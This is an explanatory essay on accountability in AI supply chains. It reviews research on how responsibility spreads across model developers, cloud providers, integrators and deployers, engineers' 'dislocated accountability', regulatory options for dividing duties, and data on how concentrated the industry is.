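# Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains

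## Why responsibility is hard to trace when many organisations build one AI system

An algorithmic supply chain is the set of organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce, deploy and use an AI system. Typically, a technology company (the developer) trains a model, a cloud company runs it on its servers, a software firm (the integrator) builds a product around it, and an organisation such as a bank, hospital or university (the deployer) uses the product on people. "Upstream" means closer to the making of the model, and "downstream" means closer to its use on people.

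When an AI system built by many organisations harms someone, it is often unclear which organisation should answer for the harm, and so which should have prevented it. Three works from 2023 address this problem. A legal analysis examines how algorithmic supply chains operate, an interview study examines how engineers see their own responsibility, and a policy paper considers how regulators could divide the duties. All three bear on which safeguards should be the responsibility of a model's developer and which should fall to the organisations that build on the model or use it.

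### Accountability and the problem of many hands

Politicians often use the word "accountability" but seldom define it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey of bills before the US Congress from 2001 to 2006. The word appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term, and most of them hardly mentioned it again. Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation that behaves openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call the organisation to account.

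Research on supply chains mostly needs the concept of accountability as a mechanism, and the standard definition comes from Bovens's earlier article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, because a company could publish everything it knows about a model without anyone having the power to question it.

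A forum also has to know whom to summon. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. Bovens describes how, in government, many officials handle a policy, and officials leave before anyone notices that their ideas worked badly. An organisation's actions then often result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Courts get around this by treating the organisation as a single actor, so they need not work out which official did what. This approach depends on there being only one organisation involved.

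The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument. She starts from the view that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Many hands make the cause hard to find at four levels. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate groups of engineers, some of them at other firms, write its modules. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so the fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

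Nissenbaum named three further barriers. Firms excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning raises all four barriers. A company that adopts a ready-made model gets a component that is already the work of many hands, then applies it to a specific task that its developer may never have considered. The developer may share the blame if it was vague about the intended use. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

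### What changed when software became a rented service

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that software is no longer produced in the way Nissenbaum described. In the 1990s a vendor collected components, built them into a product and shipped it, so one company had put the product together however many people had worked on it. Software firms now rent many of their components. A rented component stays on its owner's servers, and the customer uses it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send data to another and get a result back. Each company keeps control of its own part for as long as the product runs. A forum that once faced one organisation with many people inside it now faces a group of organisations, so the courts' shortcut no longer works as easily.

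Few companies have the data, expertise and computing power to train an advanced AI model, so it often makes sense to rent one. RPC's *AI-as-a-service* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, classes most of the AI products that businesses buy as AI as a service, meaning that a third party built the model and hosts it. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of these services made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended to do, gave smaller customers a standard contract, and charged for each request.

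Exam-proctoring software, which watches students during exams, is one example. A firm sold universities a product that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If that service recognises the faces of some groups less well than others, a fault that researchers have found in facial recognition before, the proctoring software will have the same fault. A student whom it fails to recognise will complain to the university, which has no access to Amazon's model and may not know that Amazon is involved.

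In the exam software, separate organisations do the work and each depends on the others, which is the first of four features that Cobbe and colleagues find in supply chains. Losing one proctoring firm would hardly affect Amazon, but the firm might have no product without Amazon, so Amazon has more power to set terms. Testing each component separately also doesn't establish how the whole system will behave, because a statistical guarantee for one component may fail once somebody combines it with others.

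The chains are also unstable. A video system may detect a face, send the image to another company's service to identify it, and then, depending on the result, alert a third system. Nobody can list the participants with confidence until the event is over. Companies also change their suppliers. In July 2026 Microsoft was routing some features of its apps to its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that particular pairs of companies often keep working together while the rest of the chain changes.

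Integration here refers to the reach of the largest providers, which sell to many industries and own several stages of production, from data centres and models to APIs and finished apps. These providers can use customers' data to refine the models those customers rent. The result is consolidation, with more and more supply chains running through a few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even an application that uses none of their models may run on their servers.

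In 2023 OpenAI ran entirely on Microsoft's cloud, and Cobbe and colleagues described Microsoft as the gatekeeper to its commercial services. Microsoft's exclusive licence ended in 2026, and by October OpenAI was bringing its models to Google's cloud as well, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than a hundred models, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*. No single cloud company now controls access to OpenAI's models, but the three that sell them are the same three that Cobbe and colleagues named.

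### The argument from limited visibility

From these features Cobbe and colleagues argue that there may be no organisation in a position to judge what an AI system will do to people. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Several organisations jointly produce what an AI system does, and typically none of them controls the whole chain.
2. Each organisation knows the partners it deals with directly, and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that.
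3. To assess the risks of a system, an organisation must know both how the model came about and how, and on whom, people use it.
4. Knowledge of production sits at one end of the chain and knowledge of use at the other.
5. Therefore, in many cases, no single organisation can reliably assess the risks.

Each organisation has an accountability horizon, the point in the supply chain beyond which it cannot see who is involved or what they do. In the exam case, Amazon can test its facial recognition but cannot foresee every use that customers will find for it. The university knows its students and its exam rules but cannot see the training data. Because these organisations produce the system jointly, we cannot assume that one of them is in charge and could simply find out what the others know.

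If the conclusion is right, it is awkward for a great deal of law and policy. Many proposals tell one organisation to carry out a risk or impact assessment, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that this suits supply chains at all. (They criticised the draft EU AI Act on similar grounds.)

The argument's steps follow well enough, so it depends on the claim about what organisations can know. That claim is ambiguous, because an organisation may be unaware of a risk either because nobody has told it or because nobody could. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may be unaware of a risk: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier does not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk comes from combining several suppliers' technologies and appears only in use. A duty to disclose would address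 secrecy, but not the risks that come from combination, since no supplier has that information to give. Some of the limits on what organisations can know therefore result from business decisions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) makes the same point about supply chains in general, noting that people invented them and could design them differently.

### Contracts, labels and control

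Data protection law shows what happens when legal roles don't match real control. EU law distinguishes a controller, which actually controls the processing of personal data and bears the main responsibility for it, from a processor, which acts only on the controller's instructions and has limited duties. In the UK, the controller has overall accountability for compliance, according to the data protection regulator's guidance, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* (ICO).

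EU law is usually read as making the customer of an AI service the controller and the provider a processor. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) examined how the law assigns these roles, and in 2023 Cobbe and colleagues argued that the assignment gets the relationship nearly backwards. The customer may be a small firm without AI expertise that signed a take-it-or-leave-it contract and cannot inspect the model, while the provider built the model, runs it, and largely determines what the customer's product can do. Providers typically claim in their contracts to be processors even where they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers for that use.

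The EU's Court of Justice has held repeatedly that the facts outweigh what the parties wrote in their contract, that several parties can be controllers of one chain of processing, and that a party can be a controller through its influence alone, without access to the data. It has also held that controllers do not normally answer for stages of the chain that they do not influence. These principles fit supply chains rather well, but they are hard to apply. Somebody has to sue, or a regulator has to investigate, before a court can correct the roles assigned in a contract. Joint controllers must also agree how to divide their duties, and it is hard to see how companies could do that without knowing of each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defends a similar principle for ownership, that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible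 for layers it cannot control.

Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability has, on this account, become more serious. A software vendor in the 1990s could restrict what buyers did with a program but had little control over them after the sale. A service provider can change the model, rewrite the terms or cut a customer off whenever it likes, while still disclaiming responsibility in its contract for whatever happens through the service. Some providers also send work such as data labelling to countries with weaker privacy and labour laws, which lowers their legal risk further. But a company that can withdraw its service at any time would struggle to argue that it lost all influence when the customer signed up. This continuing control is a reason to expect the provider to maintain safeguards, at least for what it can see.

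### How much can a provider see, and does it need to?

Providers can see quite a lot, because every call to an API passes through their servers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, including Cobbe and Singh, 2020) proposes that providers monitor this use for signs of misuse. In their own account, Cobbe and colleagues suggest checks on new customers, like the "know your customer" rules in finance. There is some tension in that account, which describes providers that refine their models on customers' inputs and real-world uses, but also providers that lack knowledge of those uses.

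Both descriptions can be true if the traffic reveals less than it seems to. From a stream of photographs, Amazon might infer that a customer is matching faces, and perhaps that the faces belong to students. It could not infer whether the university treats a failed match as cheating or sends an invigilator to check, which is the important part for the student. Cobbe and colleagues similarly reply that monitoring and customer checks let a provider see only one or two steps further along the chain. That answer is fair for long chains but weaker for short ones. In the exam case, two steps take Amazon as far as the university, and a provider that chose not to look that far could not blame the structure of the chain.

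Other critics could accept that nobody can trace the cause but deny that this matters. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain harms whether or not anyone proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent a harm because blame is so hard to assign when many parties are involved. A review in the online law journal Jotwell of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's article notes that the law has dealt with complicated groups of defendants before. It lists several models, including enterprise liability, which considers the business as a whole, and joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full sum from any one of several responsible parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

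This seems the more serious objection, but it does not resolve the problem. A student who lost a degree over a false match might receive money without anyone discovering why the match failed, and Bovens's definition requires an account of conduct as well as consequences. Lawmakers would also have to decide who was best placed to prevent the harm, which requires some knowledge of the chain. But a company that expects to pay for harm from problems it does not know about has a good reason to question its partners and put the answers in its contracts, so strict liability might itself help companies see further along the chain. Jotwell's reviewer also warns that rules targeting the biggest providers may protect those companies from competitors by raising the cost of entry.

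Cobbe and colleagues' claim leaves open that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account. They accept that some organisations in a chain have no meaningful effect on the outcome and that the others contribute unequally. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes much further and counts diffusion across organisations among the conditions under which accountability "cannot be achieved". The argument from limited visibility does not support this stronger claim, because it applies to many cases but not all, and is more about what organisations can assess in advance than what a court can reconstruct later.

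Cobbe and colleagues say that they offer no concrete technical or organisational proposals and want to change what researchers pay attention to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes further and would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different actors. Amazon has the most control over how well the software recognises faces, while the university knows the students and has the simplest means of prevention, which is to have a person check every failed match before anyone acts on it. A sensible division would probably give both some responsibility.

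### Are the chains really consolidating?

Researchers can now use data to check the claim that a few companies sit at the centre of most chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched Google month by month for deals and partnerships involving each of 36 developers of large models, then used a language model to extract the relationships from the pages. The resulting dataset covers November 2022 to October 2026 and includes about 9,700 organisations and other actors, drawn from more than 13,000 documents. When the team checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right on all five points examined, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

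To measure concentration, they gave each company a share *s*, its fraction of all recorded relationships between companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all shares are equal and 1 if one company has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*s*². Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
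|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |

The 3,677 companies are about as concentrated as a network of 51 equal companies, and hardware is more concentrated than anything else in the table. This broadly agrees with Cobbe and colleagues, though more companies are now prominent. Google has the most connections, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. A chip designer and two model developers now rank above Amazon, one of the three cloud companies that seemed to dominate in 2023.

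The method favours this result, however. Every search contained the name of one of the 36 developers, so the results would naturally be about those developers and their partners. All fifteen of the best-connected companies in the ranking were on the original list or belong to a group that was. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting list skews their rankings and numbers. Their shares also measure relationships rather than money, so a minor partnership counts as much as a contract for billions of dollars' worth of chips. They expect revenue shares to show more concentration, which is plausible, but the dataset cannot confirm it.

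The further finding that concentration is rising looks less secure. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% have both risen since the end of 2023. But Cen and colleagues also report an upward trend in 1/HHI, which means that more companies share the connections. This indicates falling concentration, although they count it as evidence of the opposite. One possible explanation for the conflicting measures is that many small firms have joined the network with one or two links each, which would raise the Gini coefficient even if the leading companies' own shares were shrinking.

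## Why engineers place responsibility elsewhere in the chain

Even where a provider could find out how customers use its service, whether anyone checks depends partly on whether the people who build the service think it is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (preprint 2022, journal article 2023), Widder and Nafus held 27 semi-structured interviews with practitioners about how far they thought their responsibility for harm extended. The participants came from four continents and included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men.

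The participants readily agreed that AI systems can cause harm, but nearly always thought somebody outside their team should deal with it. Widder and Nafus call this pattern dislocated accountability.

### Modularity and its opposite

In software engineering, modularity means building software from self-contained parts. Since the 1970s programmers have hidden the workings of each part behind an interface, so that other people can use it without knowing how it works. Widder and Nafus also apply the word to the work habits that go with such software. An engineer who does not need to know what is inside a component may come to feel no need to know who made it or whom the finished product will affect. Widder (2023) argues in his summary of the study, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, that modularity scatters the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions, and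 that people who cannot answer such questions find it harder to feel responsible for them.

The contrasting idea of located accountability comes from Suchman's (2002) *Located accountabilities in technology production*. Suchman, who had spent twenty years studying technology and work inside a multinational company, conceded that in some real sense no single employee is responsible for what the whole company makes. But she denied that partial knowledge and limited control excuse anyone. She argued that duties arise from the working relations between the people who make a system and those who use it or whose work it changes.

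For example, in one of Suchman's projects, lawyers at a large firm described coding documents for a database as mindless work, suited to automation or outsourcing. Her team visited the coders, found that the job took a good deal of judgement, and began designing a tool that would reduce the tedium while leaving the judgement to the coders. A team that relied on the lawyers' description would probably have built something worse.

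Suchman, like Widder and Nafus, uses "accountability" somewhat differently from Bovens, focusing on what people feel answerable for, whether or not a regulator or court is involved. An engineer might therefore have a strong sense of located accountability and still face no consequences for a bad decision.

### From the top of the chain to the bottom

Participants believed that control over harm increases as a general method becomes a product with a specific use. Even so, the interviews do not show the people closest to the finished product accepting responsibility.

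Near the top of the chain, an academic researcher had developed a general procedure for making models more accurate, and liked that its applications were potentially endless. When asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another person high in the chain compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe. If a buyer turns the pipe into gun barrels, the equipment maker cannot see how to prevent the harm. Widder and Nafus object that a better optimisation method also makes harmful systems work better. That is true, but it is equally true of faster computers, and the researcher could accept it and still not know what to do differently.

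An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled demonstrations of machine translation from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source. He also did not think it was his job to address biased translations, since his audience cared about speed and accuracy and the next engineer would already know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Cen and colleagues read the study as showing that people accept responsibility only for components under their direct control. This engineer accepted somewhat less responsibility than that, given that he had chosen the components himself.

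The third case comes from a company that built virtual-reality services for defence clients. Its technical lead distrusted Facebook and so worried about relying on its headsets, and he said the company would always vet its customers to some degree. But programme managers handled most of the contact with those customers. He welcomed this because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and the company was changing its procedures to involve him even less. The accountability horizon does not explain his position, because his own colleagues knew the customers and the company had arranged its work to limit his involvement.

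### What pushes ethics work away, and what brings it back

The division of labour often determined who was responsible before anyone had thought about it. One participant said he had no time in his working week for responsible AI. A user-experience researcher left an ethics assessment to the engineers because it was not his role, although he suspected that someone who talked to customers might do it better.

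Growth had a similar effect. One participant knew all the current clients of a machine-learning framework but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. Others saw growth as a reason not to raise ethical questions at all, because the discussion might drive customers away. Work on ethics also had low status. Teams gave the paperwork to contractors, and one woman felt stuck with the "release steps" that nobody else wanted.

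Other pressures pushed engineers toward taking responsibility. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. A team making a body-scanning product held sessions to imagine how it might upset people, tried the scanner on themselves and changed the design after pilot studies. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy law or similar rules, which give engineers a definite task and a shared vocabulary. But engineers may then attend only to harms that fit the task. One military researcher, for example, worried about measurable bias in weapons but less about whom his customers would aim them at.

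In one case, a client asked a computer-vision team for what it called "object tracking" in a garment factory. A member of the team looked through the training videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would record a worker's break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

The team's stalling probably spared some workers from surveillance, at least for a while. But the client could take the job to another firm, and the team didn't have to tell anyone else what the videos showed. The safeguard depended on colleagues willing to stall and on one employee watching the videos, and Widder and Nafus add that she may have been the only person to inspect the data.

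### Why checklists and model cards disappoint

Companies often try to make attention to ethics routine with ethics checklists and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. Widder and Nafus argue that these tools assume someone has an overview of the whole chain, when nobody in it does. One questionnaire asked about both a statistical model and the whole product and business, and the engineer answering it felt he was exceeding his authority. Another asked a speech-recognition team about secure storage, which the IT staff handled. Better documents would not have helped a student building a cancer detector from X-ray images, because he did not know how the X-ray machine produced the images.

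It is also unclear who reads the cards. When a contractor fills one in so that a team can get permission to release its code, nobody involved has much reason to think about the next company in the chain.

Widder and Nafus would keep model cards but turn them into a shared record. The developer would list the biases it knows about, and organisations further down the chain would add what they discover in use. In the exam case, the university could record which students the software kept failing to recognise, and Amazon and its other customers would then learn of a fault that Amazon's tests had missed. This seems sensible, since each organisation knows only part of the problem. But the university would be publishing evidence against itself, so it might not take part without a legal duty or some protection.

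### Three responses and what they cost

The least disruptive of Widder and Nafus's three responses is to accept modularity and divide the work better within it. A manager would decide which questions belong to engineers and which to sales, legal or user-experience staff, and each firm would pass a model card along with the model. Companies could adopt this fairly easily because they would not have to change their beliefs about growth and specialisation. However, nobody would be responsible for a harm that fell outside every assignment, and the people affected would still have no part in the process. Regulators, journalists and academics would have to raise any problems that the companies did not.

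A more ambitious response is to strengthen the links between firms. Customers could demand model cards in their contracts and ask whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received a fair wage. Suppliers could make misuse harder without trying to control every user. One team removed tools that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. A determined user could still train a recognition model, and Widder and Nafus admit that such obstacles will not stop all harmful use. They also see no guarantee that the people harmed will be heard.

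In the face-detection case, the team could add a safeguard without knowing who its users were. It needed only to recognise a likely misuse and accept a slightly less convenient product. This partly answers the pipe-maker's complaint, and suggests that a developer can owe some safeguards even when it cannot see how its product is used downstream.

The last response is to reject modularity and build software with a particular community for a particular purpose. Widder and Nafus describe a project in North Carolina in which researchers and community health workers created a patient intake form. It took 19 months of weekly meetings, then six months of meetings every two weeks. Software made this way is more likely to suit the people it serves, but it is slow to make, has no standard process and will not appeal to investors who want growth. Its makers would still need compilers and other general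 tools from upstream. This approach looks unrealistic for a whole industry, though it may be right for a service that vulnerable people depend on.

The preprint of *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* described the aim as a move from "supply chain" to "value chain" thinking, a phrase that Widder and Nafus dropped when they revised the abstract in June 2023. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) develops the idea. Attard-Frost and Widder see a supply chain as a one-way movement of goods towards consumers, whereas a value chain includes money and knowledge flowing back upstream, as well as the labour, energy and minerals that AI requires. They criticise Cobbe and colleagues, among others, for concentrating on data and software. The wider view includes harms that an analysis of data flows misses, such as water use, but it also adds many actors, which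 makes it harder to say whom a regulator should summon about a particular failure.

### Is modularity really the cause?

The interviews cannot show how common dislocated accountability is. Widder and Nafus recruited some participants through their own contacts and other participants, and finished the preprint before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They also did not compare engineers who work on components with those who build a whole product in one firm, which would be the obvious way to isolate the effect of modularity.

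Profit is the main rival to modularity as an explanation. Widder and Nafus acknowledge it but treat modularity as shaping how engineers see such pressures. An earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers passed the main responsibility to their users and typically thought about responsibility in terms of money, customers or the law. But Widder and Nafus heard similar disclaimers from university and open-source participants, who had less to sell. The profit motive can also encourage responsibility, since one company dropped a customer out of fear for its own reputation. Perhaps commercial pressure explains why firms neglect ethics work, and modularity gives engineers a respectable reason to go along with it.

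Aspen Hopkins and colleagues raise a different challenge in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, arguing that AI supply chains have too little technical modularity, the property that lets an engineer trace a fault to one part and replace it without disturbing the rest. A developer's update can introduce errors into an integrator's product without the integrator knowing or being able to reverse the change. Changing suppliers may mean retraining and retesting much of the product.

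The two papers are mostly compatible. Engineers can treat components as separate even when the components are badly entangled, and this is worse than either problem alone, because each engineer checks one part while the fault lies in how the parts interact. But Widder and Nafus seem to go too far when they call the technical practice and the culture inseparable. The remedies may also conflict, since cleaner boundaries would help people trace faults but could give engineers another reason not to look beyond their own component.

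Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. Different organisations can provide these responses. If exam software that uses Amazon's recognition model wrongly flags a student, the university can halt the disciplinary case and restore the mark, but only Amazon can improve the model.

### What later interviews found

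The pattern has continued since large language models (LLMs) arrived. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people from 12 private organisations. A product manager at a model provider described a belief that any given issue was "someone else's problem down the line", which meant that nobody ever addressed it. This failure differs slightly from the one Widder and Nafus describe, because people sometimes wrongly believed that a colleague or partner had already done the task, rather than disowning it. A clear division of duties would do more to prevent that mistake than to prevent indifference.

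Another employee, who helped customers set up an LLM service, said someone should explain its limits to everyone testing an early version. The provider had no time and trusted the customer to do it. In another sign of commercial pressure, thirteen provider employees distrusted their employer on the ethics of its LLM services but stayed to keep their jobs. About two thirds of the participants worked for LLM providers, and three of the five authors worked at ServiceNow, a software company that sells such services, so the sample leans towards the supply side.

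In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 engineers who build products on models trained by others, and surveyed 86. Of the 16 interviewed, 14 tested for failures, but only five described studying information about the model itself, three examined what was in the datasets, and half relied on outside companies to follow good practice. Most of the effort came after the choice of model had already fixed many of the risks.

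Gao and colleagues name insufficient guidance on policy and regulation as the main difficulty, although their survey respondents gave higher ratings to poor documentation and a shortage of staff. An integrator can hire more people, but it depends on the model's developer to explain how the model was built.

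## How regulators could divide duties, and what foundation models change

An integrator that asks how a model was built may get no answer, so a regulator may have to require the developer to answer. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) considers which duties regulators should place on which companies. The paper is a rapid review of existing literature, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

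Brown writes mainly about the UK, where the government planned to rely on existing regulators and to focus on companies that sell AI products to customers. He worries that these companies often need information and repairs that only their suppliers can provide.

### Four tests for assigning a duty

Brown sets out four principles for deciding where a duty should go. Under transparency, a regulator asks what information each company can supply. Developers can provide model cards, as well as datasheets that describe training data. Customers can report faults, and developers can warn customers before changing or withdrawing a model. Brown also recommends keeping dated copies of AI systems, so that investigators can examine the version that caused a harm. These copies matter most for rented models, which may have changed by the time anyone complains.

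Information achieves little if nobody acts on it, so the next test is who has, or could be given, a reason to deal with the risk. Brown draws on Widder and Nafus's finding that engineers see dealing with harms as somebody else's job. A regulator could require the company using a system to make sure its suppliers have assessed the risks, or require the developer to sell only to customers that agree to assess them. The first option is easier to enforce in the UK, because the company using the system is probably there and the developer may not be.

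Efficacy concerns who can find and fix a problem most effectively. Brown cites a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without testing its component parts, since neither the buyer nor the dealer knew much about how it was made. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the nearest equivalent to Buick, which assembled the car, is the integrator, and an integrator that rents a model can test its answers but cannot inspect its inner workings.

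Brown calls his last principle accountability, but he uses the word more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean what contracts can and cannot settle. A contract can oblige a supplier to hand over documents, fix reported faults or share the cost of a fine. Contracts work badly for small firms, which usually have to accept a large provider's standard terms. Brown suggests that regulators issue guidance on these contracts, which might help a little but would not give small firms more bargaining power.

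### Renting a model and taking it over

The answers depend heavily on how the customer gets the model. If the customer can reach it only through an API, only the developer can change the model or its training data. The developer can also block some uses and monitor others. Brown would therefore give the developer the main responsibility for finding and fixing risks.

If the developer hands over the model and the customer retrains it on its own data, the developer knows less about how the new version behaves and has less control over its use. More of the responsibility then moves to the customer, which will need staff who can test the result. It still needs to know how the developer trained and tested the original. (Brown uses "deployer" for a company that retrains a model as well as for one that simply uses it, so some of his deployers are really integrators.)

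In the exam case, Amazon runs the facial recognition model and so should test and correct it. If the proctoring firm had bought the model and retrained it on photographs of students, the firm would have to test the retrained version itself. Under either arrangement, the university should have a person check failed matches. How the developer supplies the model mostly affects the division of duties between the developer and the integrator.

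### What foundation models change

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used to build many different applications. Its developer cannot foresee all of those applications, and each may fall under a different regulator. A fault in the model can also affect every product that uses it. European civil-society groups quoted by Brown estimate that several hundred applications might depend on one model.

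When a foundation model's uses can't be foreseen, regulators have a reason to place duties on downstream companies, which know what their products are for. But a fault shared across those products is a reason to place duties on the upstream developer, who can correct it once, while hundreds of integrators would each have to find it and work around it.

Brown's main example is a recruitment service. A developer trains a foundation model on proprietary, public and scraped data. A software firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular task) on data from its clients. The firm does this through the developer's API, so the developer still hosts the model even though the firm has changed how it behaves. Employers and recruitment agencies use the service to help decide which applicants to hire.

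Brown would require the developer to test the foundation model for bias and poor performance, because only the developer has enough access to do this properly. The developer would also keep the fine-tuned version's model card and datasheet up to date, and downstream companies could retrieve them at any time.

The software firm would have a similar duty to test its own version. This seems right, because the clients' data could introduce a bias that the original model lacked. If the data includes those clients' past hiring decisions, for instance, the service may learn to repeat their prejudices.

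The employer has to comply with equality law and take account of the official code of practice on employment. It also knows the job and the applicants, so its staff are the natural people to review the recommendations. If it notices that the service keeps rejecting a particular group, it should tell the software firm, which may need to pass the report on to the developer.

In Brown's account, the software firm and the employers could show the developer's documents to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, as evidence that they do not discriminate, and to the data protection regulator. But a model card describes a model, and the Commission would want to know what happened to the applicants. An employer with an excellent model card could still discriminate, for instance if its managers followed the recommendations selectively, so it would also need records of its own decisions.

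### Does giving up control reduce responsibility?

Developers release models in many ways, from keeping them in-house to publishing them for anyone to download. Brown argues that a developer with more control over how people use its model should bear more responsibility. A company that hosts a chatbot can filter its answers, watch for misuse and close accounts, so regulators can reasonably expect it to do so.

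Openly released models are a hard case for this rule. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor them or take the copies back. It can publish the model under a licence that forbids certain uses, but Brown notes that nobody yet knows how well such licences prevent misuse. People who download the model can inspect, test and retrain it in ways that API customers cannot. Mozilla, which develops open-source software, argued that the law should exempt open models not offered as a commercial service, provided the developer publishes what downstream companies need to comply.

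Taken literally, the rule would let a developer shed its duties by giving up control. That would be strange, because the developer controls everything up to a model's release, including the training data, the tests, and the decision to publish. It seems better to separate the safeguards that need continuing control, such as monitoring, from those that a developer can complete before release.

The EU drew a similar line in 2026, when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website, should follow up reports of misuse. When users get around the safeguards, the correction that can reasonably be expected depends partly on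 how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. An open release therefore reduces what the provider must do afterwards, but the provider must still take precautions beforehand. These recitals concern only this ban, though the same distinction would make sense for other risks.

### When the four tests disagree

Suppose the recruitment service ranks women below equally qualified men because of a bias in the foundation model. The employer has a strong incentive to act, since it could face a discrimination claim. The developer knows most about the training data and is the only company that can correct the model. The software firm has contracts with both, but probably cannot renegotiate its contract with the developer.

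Brown does not rank the tests, so a regulator could use them to justify placing the duty on almost any of the three companies. A regulator could sensibly begin with efficacy. The law can create an incentive by threatening a fine, and it can order a company to disclose information, but it cannot easily enable a small software firm to repair somebody else's model. Under this approach, the developer would have to correct the bias, while the software firm and the employer would have to look for it in their own results and report what they found.

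This order fails if the developer is abroad and the regulator cannot enforce rules against it. The regulator might then have to require domestic companies to buy only from developers that supply test results and agree to fix faults. This is weaker, particularly if few developers will agree, but it gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

### What gets lost between companies

All of this relies on companies passing useful information to each other. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works when a company must explain an automated decision. Their example is a hiring system built from four firms' models. The first reads a CV, the second extracts the relevant text, the third predicts the candidate's quality and the fourth recommends whether to hire. The last firm cannot examine the other models directly, so it combines its suppliers' explanations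 with an explanation of its own model.

The explanations are estimates of how much a small change in each input would change the result. Each contains some error, and the next firm multiplies that error when it combines the estimates. If *E* is the expected squared error at the top of a chain with *d* stages, the expected squared error at the bottom is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

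where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. When *C* is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Hopkins and colleagues also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. The longer the chain, and the more suppliers each firm had, the less the combined explanation resembled one made with access to the whole system. Someone who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection.

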